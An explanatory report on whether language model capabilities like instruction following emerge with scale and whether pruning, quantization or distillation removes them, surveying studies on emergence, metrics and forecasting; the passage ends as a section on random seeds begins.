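# How language model capabilities such as instruction following appear with scale, and whether compression removes them

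## Model sizes, capabilities and compression methods

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its scale is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of which are connection weights. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions. A capability is something a model can do reliably under a stated test. The range of sizes raises the questions of whether small models lack some capabilities that large ones have, and whether compressing a large model to reduce its memory use removes those same capabilities while leaving the rest of the model intact.

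Compression can damage some capabilities more than others. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, processes text through sixteen layers in sequence. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of them in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. The model's score on function calling (writing a correctly formed request to another program) fell to zero, while its score on instruction following (doing what a prompt asks, including constraints on form, instead of merely continuing the text) fell to 43% of its original value. Interpreting these results requires knowing how the tests work, how researchers choose which layers to remove, and what kind of model Llama-3.2-1B was before the removal.

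### Model families

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together, with similar architecture and training data. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. Its six dense models have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they all went through the same three stages of pretraining, on about 36 trillion tokens in total. The smallest has 28 layers and the largest has 64.

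Comparing model sizes within one family holds most of the training recipe fixed. Differences in recipe can cause large errors in comparisons across families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the Qwen team measured 26.3% for Google's Gemma-3-1B, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.8% with roughly half the parameters. Plotting Gemma-3-1B next to Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 62.6%, would suggest a threshold between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The six Qwen3 scores, in order of model size, show no sign of one: 52.8%, 62.6%, 73.0%, 76.9%, 81.1% and 83.6%.

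*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents the most tightly controlled model family, which was built for research. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. However, the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Each model was also trained on only about 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used for Qwen3, so a capability that appears at one size in Pythia may appear at a different size in a current model.

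According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement, the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Comparing Llama models of different sizes therefore partly measures the effects of compression. Dhoka and colleagues also removed layers from a model that Meta had already pruned.

### What "appears with scale" can mean

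The weakest claim is that scores rise with model size. The Qwen3 scores on MMLU show this, and so do scores on instruction following. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering score 72.5 on a standard instruction-following test at 1.7 billion parameters, 81.9 at 4 billion and 85.0 at 8 billion, so the ability does not appear suddenly within that range.

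A stronger claim is that some capabilities are absent below a certain model size and present above it. The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls a capability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it. For example, models in OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 family scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction below 13 billion parameters. The paper also lists instruction following as an emergent capability. In one set of experiments, training on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at 68 billion.

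Wei and colleagues cautioned that such a threshold is not a fixed property of the capability. Better data can lower it, and other researchers soon got instruction following out of smaller models with a different architecture. On MMLU, only the 175-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family scored clearly above guessing, whereas Qwen3-0.6B now does so with about a three-hundredth of the parameters. The two models differ much less in training compute. By the usual rule of thumb (six arithmetic operations per parameter per token), Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Most of the apparent drop in the threshold therefore comes from training a small model for far longer. A claim that a capability "needs" a certain number of parameters is hard to interpret without knowing the amount of training.

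The strongest claim is that some internal mechanism exists only above a certain model size. An internal capability is a computation that researchers have demonstrated by intervening on the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text), not only by scoring its answers. Test scores alone cannot establish that such a mechanism exists. Biderman and colleagues found that, from about 45% of the way through training, the accuracy of Pythia models with 2.8 billion or more parameters tracked how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. Smaller Pythia models largely lacked this effect. The difference may reflect a mechanism that the small models do not have, but the evidence for it comes only from the models' answers.

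Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A mechanism could develop smoothly as model size increases while the score jumps, because nearly correct answers earn no credit. A score could also rise smoothly even though a dozen separate mechanisms each appear abruptly at a different size, because averaging smooths out the steps.

### Training a model to follow instructions, and testing it

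Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model. Given the prompt "Suggest three names for a bakery", a base model may well continue with "Suggest three names for a café", because the prompt resembles an item in a list of exercises. Further training turns the base model into an instruct model, which responds to the same prompt with three names.

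Developers do this in several steps. For the Llama 3.2 models, Meta repeated three procedures: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example prompts with good responses; rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the best for training; and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The Qwen team also used reinforcement learning, with rewards for meeting requirements on content, format and length. For its smaller models, the team skipped most of these steps and trained on the larger models' outputs instead. Two instruct models from one family can therefore differ in tuning as well as size, so base models are better for studying the effects of scale.

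The most common test of instruction following is IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each of which adds one or more constraints to an ordinary request. Qualities such as humor are a matter of opinion, so IFEval uses only constraints that a simple program can check, for example by searching the response for commas when the prompt bans them. The 25 types of constraint also include a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an exact number of bullet points and output in JSON (a structured data format).

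IFEval yields four scores, and papers do not always report the same one. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets every constraint, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two of three constraints scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second. Each measure has a strict and a loose version. The loose version repeats the check after removing formatting marks, the first line or the last line, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" does not cause a failure. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 83.6% on strict instruction-level accuracy.

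IFEval's design makes scoring objective, but it doesn't measure whether a response makes sense. A damaged model that outputs gibberish without commas passes the comma check, and the quality of the bakery names doesn't affect the score. In compression research, IFEval can therefore miss a loss of coherence, and it can also record a total failure when a model has lost only its ability to format responses correctly.

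### Pruning

Zhu, Li and colleagues report in *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* that GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Pruning reduces memory use by deleting parts of a trained model, which can be of very different kinds.

- **Single weights.** The procedure sets individual weights to zero. Each weight matrix keeps its shape, so the model runs faster only with special software or hardware.
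- **Width.** The procedure removes whole units inside each layer, either attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) or channels of the MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each position separately. The matrices really do shrink.
- **Depth.** The procedure removes entire layers. This is possible at all because a layer in these models adds its result to its input, so the input can pass straight on to the next layer if the layer is missing.

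Every method needs a rule for what to delete. A widespread rule estimates how much the model's loss, its prediction error on some sample text, would change if a weight became zero. To first order, that change is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight times the weight itself:

importance of w = | (∂L/∂w) × w |

Suppose one weight is 2.0 with a slope of 0.001, and another is 0.5 with a slope of 0.02. Multiplying each weight by its slope gives importances of 0.002 and 0.01, so the larger weight is removed first. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to width pruning in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They run 32 examples through the model and compute all the slopes in one backward pass. They then add up the importances within each attention head or MLP channel, rank these units within their layer and delete the lowest. The formula is an approximation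 that ignores how weights interact, and it becomes less accurate as more weights are removed at once.

For depth pruning the standard score is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced. A layer receives a vector x for each token and passes on a vector y. Block Influence is one minus the cosine similarity of the two, averaged over all tokens in a sample of text:

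BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A layer that leaves the direction of the vector unchanged scores 0, and one that turns it by ten degrees scores about 0.015. Researchers run the sample text through the model, record the vectors before and after every layer, compute the scores and delete the layers with the lowest. Dhoka and colleagues chose their two Llama layers this way.

The assumption that a layer which changes little matters little is doubtful. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time from three models and compared the cosine score with the actual loss of accuracy on ten datasets. The cosine ranking misplaced a layer in 93.8% of cases, and badly misplaced it in 53.6%. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo looked unimportant, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.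 The researchers explain that later layers can amplify a small change until it determines the output, and they prove that a layer's cosine score can be arbitrarily close to zero while the model's accuracy depends entirely on that layer. Block Influence is still a decent way to find a group of layers that a model can lose with little harm to its average score, but it is a poor guide to what one layer does for one capability. When a capability vanishes after such a cut, the capability may be fragile, or the cut may just have removed a layer that happened to be important for it.

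The choice of rule also matters when deleting single weights. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compares two rules for cutting Gemma 3 4B to 30% of its weights. Deleting the smallest weights raised the model's loss on mathematics by 20.6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signal reaching it and deletes the weights with the lowest scores, raised the loss by 2.1 nats.

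For models of up to about 15 billion parameters, NVIDIA advises developers to prefer narrowing layers over removing them, assuming the model is retrained afterwards. Men and colleagues got better results from removing layers, but they scored models straight after the cut. This report calls short further training that repairs a pruned model "recovery training"; some papers call it "healing".

### Quantization

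Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Four bits can encode sixteen values. A simple scheme takes a small group of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, divides that by 7 to get a step size, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. For the weights 0.31, −0.70, 0.12 and 0.04 the step is 0.10:

| Original weight | In steps of 0.10 | Stored integer | Value the model then uses |
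|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The group now takes a quarter of its former 16-bit space, plus a little for the step size. An outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the second weight were −2.80, the step would be 0.40, and the other three weights would round to 0.40, 0 and 0. Some practical methods limit this error by keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The widely used GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error from those it has.

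Zhu and colleagues distinguish post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without retraining it, from quantization-aware training, which retrains the model to adapt to the rounding. Developers routinely ship quantized models. On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, Meta offers quantized versions of the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 instruct models, which handle at most 8,000 tokens of text instead of the original 128,000.

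### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In its simplest form the student just trains on text that the teacher wrote. The more informative form uses the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position each of them assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Write P(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and Q(v) for the student's. The loss at that position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

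loss = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average loss over many positions. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good, so a student can learn a lot from comparatively little text.

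This direct form of the method needs a common vocabulary because P and Q have to refer to the same tokens. Model families are convenient because their members share a vocabulary. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher for Qwen3-0.6B, 8B for 4B, and 32B for 14B. The Qwen team distilled its smaller instruct models in two phases. It first trained the students on responses generated by the teachers, then had the students generate their own responses and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities on those. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full tuning process.

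The question of whether compression removes a capability applies less well to distillation than to pruning and quantization, which start from a model that has the capability. A student with newly initialized weights never had it, so if the student lacks something the teacher can do, either the training text did not require it or the student is too small to learn it. Llama-3.2-1B is a mixed case, because Meta pruned a larger model and then trained the smaller one with distillation.

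### Measuring what is left

The simplest measure of damage is retention, the compressed model's score s divided by the original model's score s₀. Averaging retention over many tests can hide large losses on individual tests. When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B, average retention over their benchmarks was 86%, and the MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but the score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

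Retention also flatters multiple-choice tests, because a model that has lost everything still guesses. The chance-corrected score subtracts the part that guessing earns, k, from both numbers:

chance-corrected score = (s − k) / (s₀ − k)

If compression lowers a model's accuracy on a four-option test (k = 0.25) from 0.65 to 0.35, retention is 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%, but the chance-corrected score is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. If accuracy fell to 0.25, the level expected from random guessing, retention would still be 38%. After Llama-3.2-1B lost two layers, its chance-corrected score on MMLU was −0.05, just below chance, even though its retention was 0.76, compared with 0.43 for instruction following.

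That correction is less precise when the original model was weak. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 0.07 above chance on MMLU before the cut, in a sample of 300 questions with a sampling error of around 0.025, so the corrected score could easily be off by a third in either direction. Still, the −0.05 does establish that the 0.76 was no evidence of surviving knowledge.

Chance correction also doesn't account for the difference between choosing an answer and writing one. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, argue that this difference has muddled earlier comparisons, because the capabilities reported as fragile usually require exact written output, while those reported as robust are usually tested by multiple choice. In their own tests of function calling on damaged models, 68% of the new errors were format errors, and in 77% of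 those the model had named the right function with the right arguments. A score of zero on function calling, like Llama-3.2-1B's, may therefore mean that the model can no longer write the call in the required syntax, even when it still picks the right function.

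## Benchmark scores across the sizes of one family

The evidence for size thresholds began with scaling curves, which plot a benchmark score against the size or training compute of the models in a family. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected curves from several families and identified those that fit their definition of an emergent capability, meaning that scores stayed near chance for several sizes and then rose well above it. Such a jump is hard to predict from the smaller models because their scores show no upward trend.

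### Two curves from 2022

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the best-known curve, for three-digit addition, with accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On an arithmetic benchmark that also included subtraction and two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy began to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, an early Google family. The 68-billion LaMDA model had used about five times as much training compute as the 13-billion GPT-3 model.

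The second curve is for Word in Context, a test in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla family. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled its PaLM family, which reads in the usual single direction, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the largest model scored clearly above chance. So a curve that stays flat up to the largest available model is weak evidence that more scale won't help.

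The thresholds in the 2022 list range from 40 million parameters, for eight-digit addition with written intermediate steps, to 540 billion for Word in Context. They also differ between families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored close to chance. PaLM 62B also used less training compute than GPT-3, so better data or a better design must have contributed to its higher scores.

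### FLAN and the threshold for instruction tuning

Instruction following got onto the list through an experiment by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021). In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they tested whether fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions would help it with kinds of task it had never trained on. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset that put the task into words, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". To test a model on one cluster, they left that whole cluster out of its fine-tuning. A model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had therefore seen no inference dataset during fine-tuning.

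FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of a LaMDA base model with 137 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples in the prompt. The researchers repeated the tuning at five sizes: 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They tuned each model on about 40 tasks and tested it on inference, commonsense reasoning and answering questions from memory. Tuning raised scores substantially at the two largest sizes but lowered them at 8 billion parameters and below.

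Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that limited capacity could explain this, but did not test the idea. Learning some 40 tasks may fill up a small model, leaving it worse at everything else. A large model would also use some capacity on those tasks, but would have enough left to learn to follow instructions in general, which it could then apply to new tasks. They could have tested this by tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on fewer tasks and checking whether the harm shrank.

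The experiment included no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The score also measured the net effect of tuning on unfamiliar tasks. A small model might have become better at following instructions and still scored lower because it had lost something else.

### Instruction tuning in smaller models

Soon after FLAN, other researchers got similar behavior below the threshold, from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then tuned its InstructGPT models with human feedback, and raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models across a broad set of uses.

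By 2026, instruction tuning improved accuracy at the model sizes where FLAN had found that it did harm. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models of 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" and a list of up to 150 labels, and had to reply with only the correct label. In all six matched pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct model had the higher average accuracy, by between 0.012 and 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0.538 to 0.632, but Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.632 to 0.644.

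This test differs from the FLAN experiment, which kept the target task out of training. Developers seldom publish their tuning data, and it may well include intent classification. Requiring a bare label also rewards clean formatting, which instruct models are heavily trained to produce. Still, a model of 8 billion parameters or fewer clearly has enough capacity to benefit from instruction tuning, so the capacity explanation can't be right if it rests on parameter count alone.

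As on MMLU, differences in training recipe could outweigh size. Among base models, Pythia-6.9B scored 0.130, while Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.205 with about a fourteenth of the parameters. Within one family, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct scored 0.036, slightly below the 360-million-parameter version at 0.048.

Tuning does little for the smallest models. Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, trained models of 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard, and then tuned them on conversations and on questions with answers. Tuning brought small gains when the researchers then fine-tuned the models for specific tasks, but no consistent gain otherwise. They suspect that tuning pushed such small models toward a narrow skill at the expense of general language ability, which is close to FLAN's explanation. But these models had little training data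 as well as few parameters, and the tests didn't require them to write a response, so the result is weak evidence of where instruction following begins.

The broadest evidence on IFEval, a test built from constraints that a program can check, comes from a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, as described by Berti and colleagues. Sun and Wang modeled the scores of 4,569 models from a public leaderboard as a smooth function of size, allowing for differences in architecture. They found no sharp transition on IFEval or the other eleven benchmarks, and IFEval scores declined beyond roughly 84 billion parameters. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps within families, because the average would look gradual if each family jumped at a different size.

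### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that base models already have most of the instruction-following ability that all of these experiments treat as something tuning adds. They trained 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on responses without the instructions. This training could not teach a model which response belongs to which request. An AI judge then compared the models' answers with those of models tuned normally on the same dataset. The models trained on responses alone won more than 40% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while base models without further training won fewer than 10%.

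Training on a single narrow task also made models follow general instructions, though less well. Hewitt and colleagues trained separate models on poems, recipes, school mathematics, short Python programs and records of chess games. A model trained only on mathematics problems still answered a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe. Only the chess model failed to follow general instructions reasonably well.

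Their last experiment involved no training at all. They wrote three rules that give each token w a score r(w), and combined the rules with the base model's probabilities at every step:

new probability of w ∝ (base model's probability of w) × e^r(w)

The first rule gradually raises the score of the token that ends the response, up to +15 at the 250th token. This multiplies the odds of stopping by about 20 at the 50th token and about three million at the 250th. The second lowers the scores of a few tokens, such as an opening angle bracket, that base models use to repeat the prompt's formatting. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the response, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). With these rules, Llama 2 7B won about 24% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version.

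Such crude changes can work because the base model already gives a good response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. But it gives an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a list of more questions. Tuning has to make those continuations less likely, and it can do so without teaching the model which responses fit which instructions.

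An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained base models of 2 and 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 family on responses alone. Human evaluators judged 84% of the smaller model's responses acceptable and 90% of the larger one's, averaged over three training datasets. The improvement is modest and shows no sign of a threshold, and the larger model was also pretrained on four times as many tokens (8 trillion against 2 trillion).

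An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the training responses, again without showing the models the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The models then refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on complete pairs of requests and responses. To do that, a model has to understand a request well enough to match it to a reason for refusing that it has seen only in a response.

Instructions in the training data still help. An and colleagues found that when evaluators preferred the conventionally tuned model, its responses often had a format better suited to the request. That matters for tests such as IFEval, which score only form. In the FLAN study, too, removing the instructions from the tuning data made the 137-billion-parameter model substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks. The FLAN result and those of the two 2024 studies can both be correct, because the FLAN study used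 standard benchmark tasks, many of which require one particular answer, while the 2024 studies had people or an AI judge rate open-ended responses. Models learn to connect a request with a fitting response during pretraining, and tuning on instructions improves their choice of form.

FLAN's threshold therefore marked the model size at which one tuning recipe began to do more good than harm. Smaller models probably already had the underlying ability. It is unclear how small a model can be and still have it, because An and colleagues tested none with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

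### The objection that sharp metrics make sharp jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps in benchmark scores come from the researcher's choice of metric, and that the models themselves improve smoothly with scale.

Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors at different positions are independent. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all 20 tokens are right, which happens with probability p^20. The expected number of wrong tokens is 20(1 − p), which changes linearly with p.

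| Per-token accuracy p | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match (p^20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

If four models of increasing size had these per-token accuracies, the exact-match column would look like an emergent ability and the middle column like steady progress. IFEval has the same property on a smaller scale, so prompt-level accuracy rises more steeply than instruction-level accuracy. A model that meets each constraint 60% of the time satisfies only 22% of prompts with three independent constraints, while a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time satisfies 73% of them.

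Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.70, the chance of an exact match is about 1 in 1,250, so a model will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for the GPT-3 family and found that the small models performed above chance on arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of an answer needed correcting, accuracy on the same tasks improved gradually with size. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, nobody had claimed emergent abilities for vision models, whose developers use more lenient metrics, but Schaeffer deliberately produced a jump by scoring a vision model more strictly.

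Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks that they classed as emergent. The loss on the correct answer fell steadily as small models grew, even while their accuracy stayed flat. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model has to match only a single letter, not a long string.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also change abruptly, however, because the test takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the best wrong option has a probability of 0.30, raising the correct option from 0.20 to 0.29 leaves the answer wrong, but raising it to 0.31 makes it correct. If many questions are in a similar position, their answers will all become correct at about the same model size.

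Berti and colleagues doubt that Schaeffer's team explained away the arithmetic results. They note that for the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one token away from correct but is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the accuracy curves are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between 10 and 100 billion parameters look gentle. Both complaints are fair. They show that a model's usefulness can improve suddenly while its probabilities improve smoothly, but not that anything abrupt happened inside the models. For example, someone who needs correct sums gets little use from a model with p = 0.80 but a lot from one with p = 0.99.

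### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

A stronger reply is to show that the jump remains under a continuous metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing and then rose sharply. They rescored both tests with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps remained under both measures, neither of which depends on which option the model ranks first.

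Berti and colleagues describe another case from a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, which also offers an explanation. Gu's team trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies and measured how much of the biographical information each model learned. Models below a certain size learned almost none of it, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, while larger models learned it quickly. The transition appeared in the loss itself, which is a continuous measure, so a pass mark could not have created it.

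Their account treats a model as having a fixed budget of capacity, which training spends wherever it reduces the loss most. A small model gains more by improving on web text than by storing biographies. As models grow, further improvement on web text becomes harder to get, and at some size the biographies become the better investment. The theory predicts how common a fact must be before a model with M parameters learns it:

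threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. With α = 0.3, a model ten times as large would learn facts that occur about a twentieth as often. Under this account, a size threshold can be real and still depend on the training data, because doubling the share of biographies lowers the size at which a model learns them.

Some evidence offered against the metric objection is less relevant to model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. This supports the idea that a network can reorganize suddenly, but a sudden change during one training run doesn't imply one between a smaller model and a larger one.

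Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude from this literature that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. Most published curves also use a single training run at each size, so some of their jumps may reflect differences between random seeds.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Du and colleagues went further and proposed dropping size from the definition. In their experiments, models of all three sizes began to score above chance on a given test at about the same pretraining loss, whether a small model had reached that loss after long training or a large one after short training. They therefore call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Write L for the loss, η for the threshold, and set the score so that guessing earns zero:

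score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. The loss in turn depends on the number of parameters N. For a fixed amount of training data it follows

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

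So a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size whenever a family's models all train on the same amount of data, as the GPT-3 models did. In the formula, more or better data lowers L∞, which widens the gap η − L∞ and lowers the size threshold. With α = 0.3, widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the required number of parameters by just over half. This is why Qwen3-0.6B scores above chance on MMLU.

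Later work supports the idea in a simpler setting. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes transformers of several sizes that learned to recognize and continue sequences from earlier in their input. The larger models acquired these skills after fewer training examples. The differences between sizes mostly disappeared when the results were plotted against loss. One skill appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in every model, and another at slightly above 0.1. In one version of the test, however, the smallest model acquired the skill at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

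Loss does not fully predict benchmark scores either. In a 2025 experiment that Berti and colleagues summarize, Elhady and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B in Basque, once on Basque text alone and once with 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on Basque text. The version trained with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests in Basque between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Without English, the model lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within the first 2,000 steps, but this did not show in its loss. Loss is even harder to compare between families, because it depends on the text and on how each model splits that text into tokens.

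### Predicting a jump from smaller models

If thresholds follow from loss, developers might be able to forecast them, since loss falls predictably with scale. But small models on the flat part of a curve all get the same score, which makes the threshold hard to forecast from them. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, address this problem by fine-tuning the small models on the task. A fine-tuned model begins to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at a smaller size, and more fine-tuning data lowers that size further.

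The researchers fine-tune several small models on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they fit a curve in which performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls to a certain point, and then improves linearly as the loss falls further. Next, they fit a formula, which they call an emergence law, to how that point shifts with the amount of data, and extrapolate to almost no data. This estimates when a model will be able to do the task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning.

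On benchmarks with known jumps, the method predicted emergence in models with up to four times the training compute of the largest model used for the fit. The historical gaps are much larger. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the 68-billion-parameter model that FLAN's tuning helped used about 18 times as much training compute as the 8-billion-parameter model that it harmed, so a forecast from the smaller model would have stopped well short of the larger one.

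Other methods look for progress that the usual score doesn't show. In 2023, Hu and colleagues measured very small probabilities of success by sampling answers until the model produced a correct one. In the 20-token example, a model with p = 0.70 would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, which is too rare to show up on an ordinary test but can be measured with enough samples and used for extrapolation. Hu and colleagues tried this only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed predicting a larger model's loss first, then using the loss to predict its test score. Berti and colleagues report that these forecasts had relative errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

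Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues traced the problem to the incorrect answer choices. Accuracy depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer and how it divides the rest among the incorrect ones, and that division does not follow a simple trend with size. Averaging over questions can also hide progress. In 2024, Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These patterns canceled out over a range of sizes, so the average stayed flat and then jumped. Forecasting from the easy and hard questions separately worked better than fitting a single curve to the average.

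Nearly all of these successes concern jumps that researchers already knew about. Barez and colleagues similarly note that researchers have mostly identified early-warning signs inside models after training, then traced them back through earlier saved copies of the model. Researchers testing a method on a known jump already know which task to examine, whereas a developer looking for an unexpected capability would have to choose the task before any model could do it.

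## Training the same model many times

Training the same model twice on the same data produces different networks if the random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the text. A curve with one model per size therefore mixes the effect of scale with random variation between runs. If a skill is missing at 1 billion parameters and present at 3 billion, it may be that no 1-billion-parameter model can learn it, or that this one happened not to. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it gives a small model have no meaningful relation to those it gives a large one.

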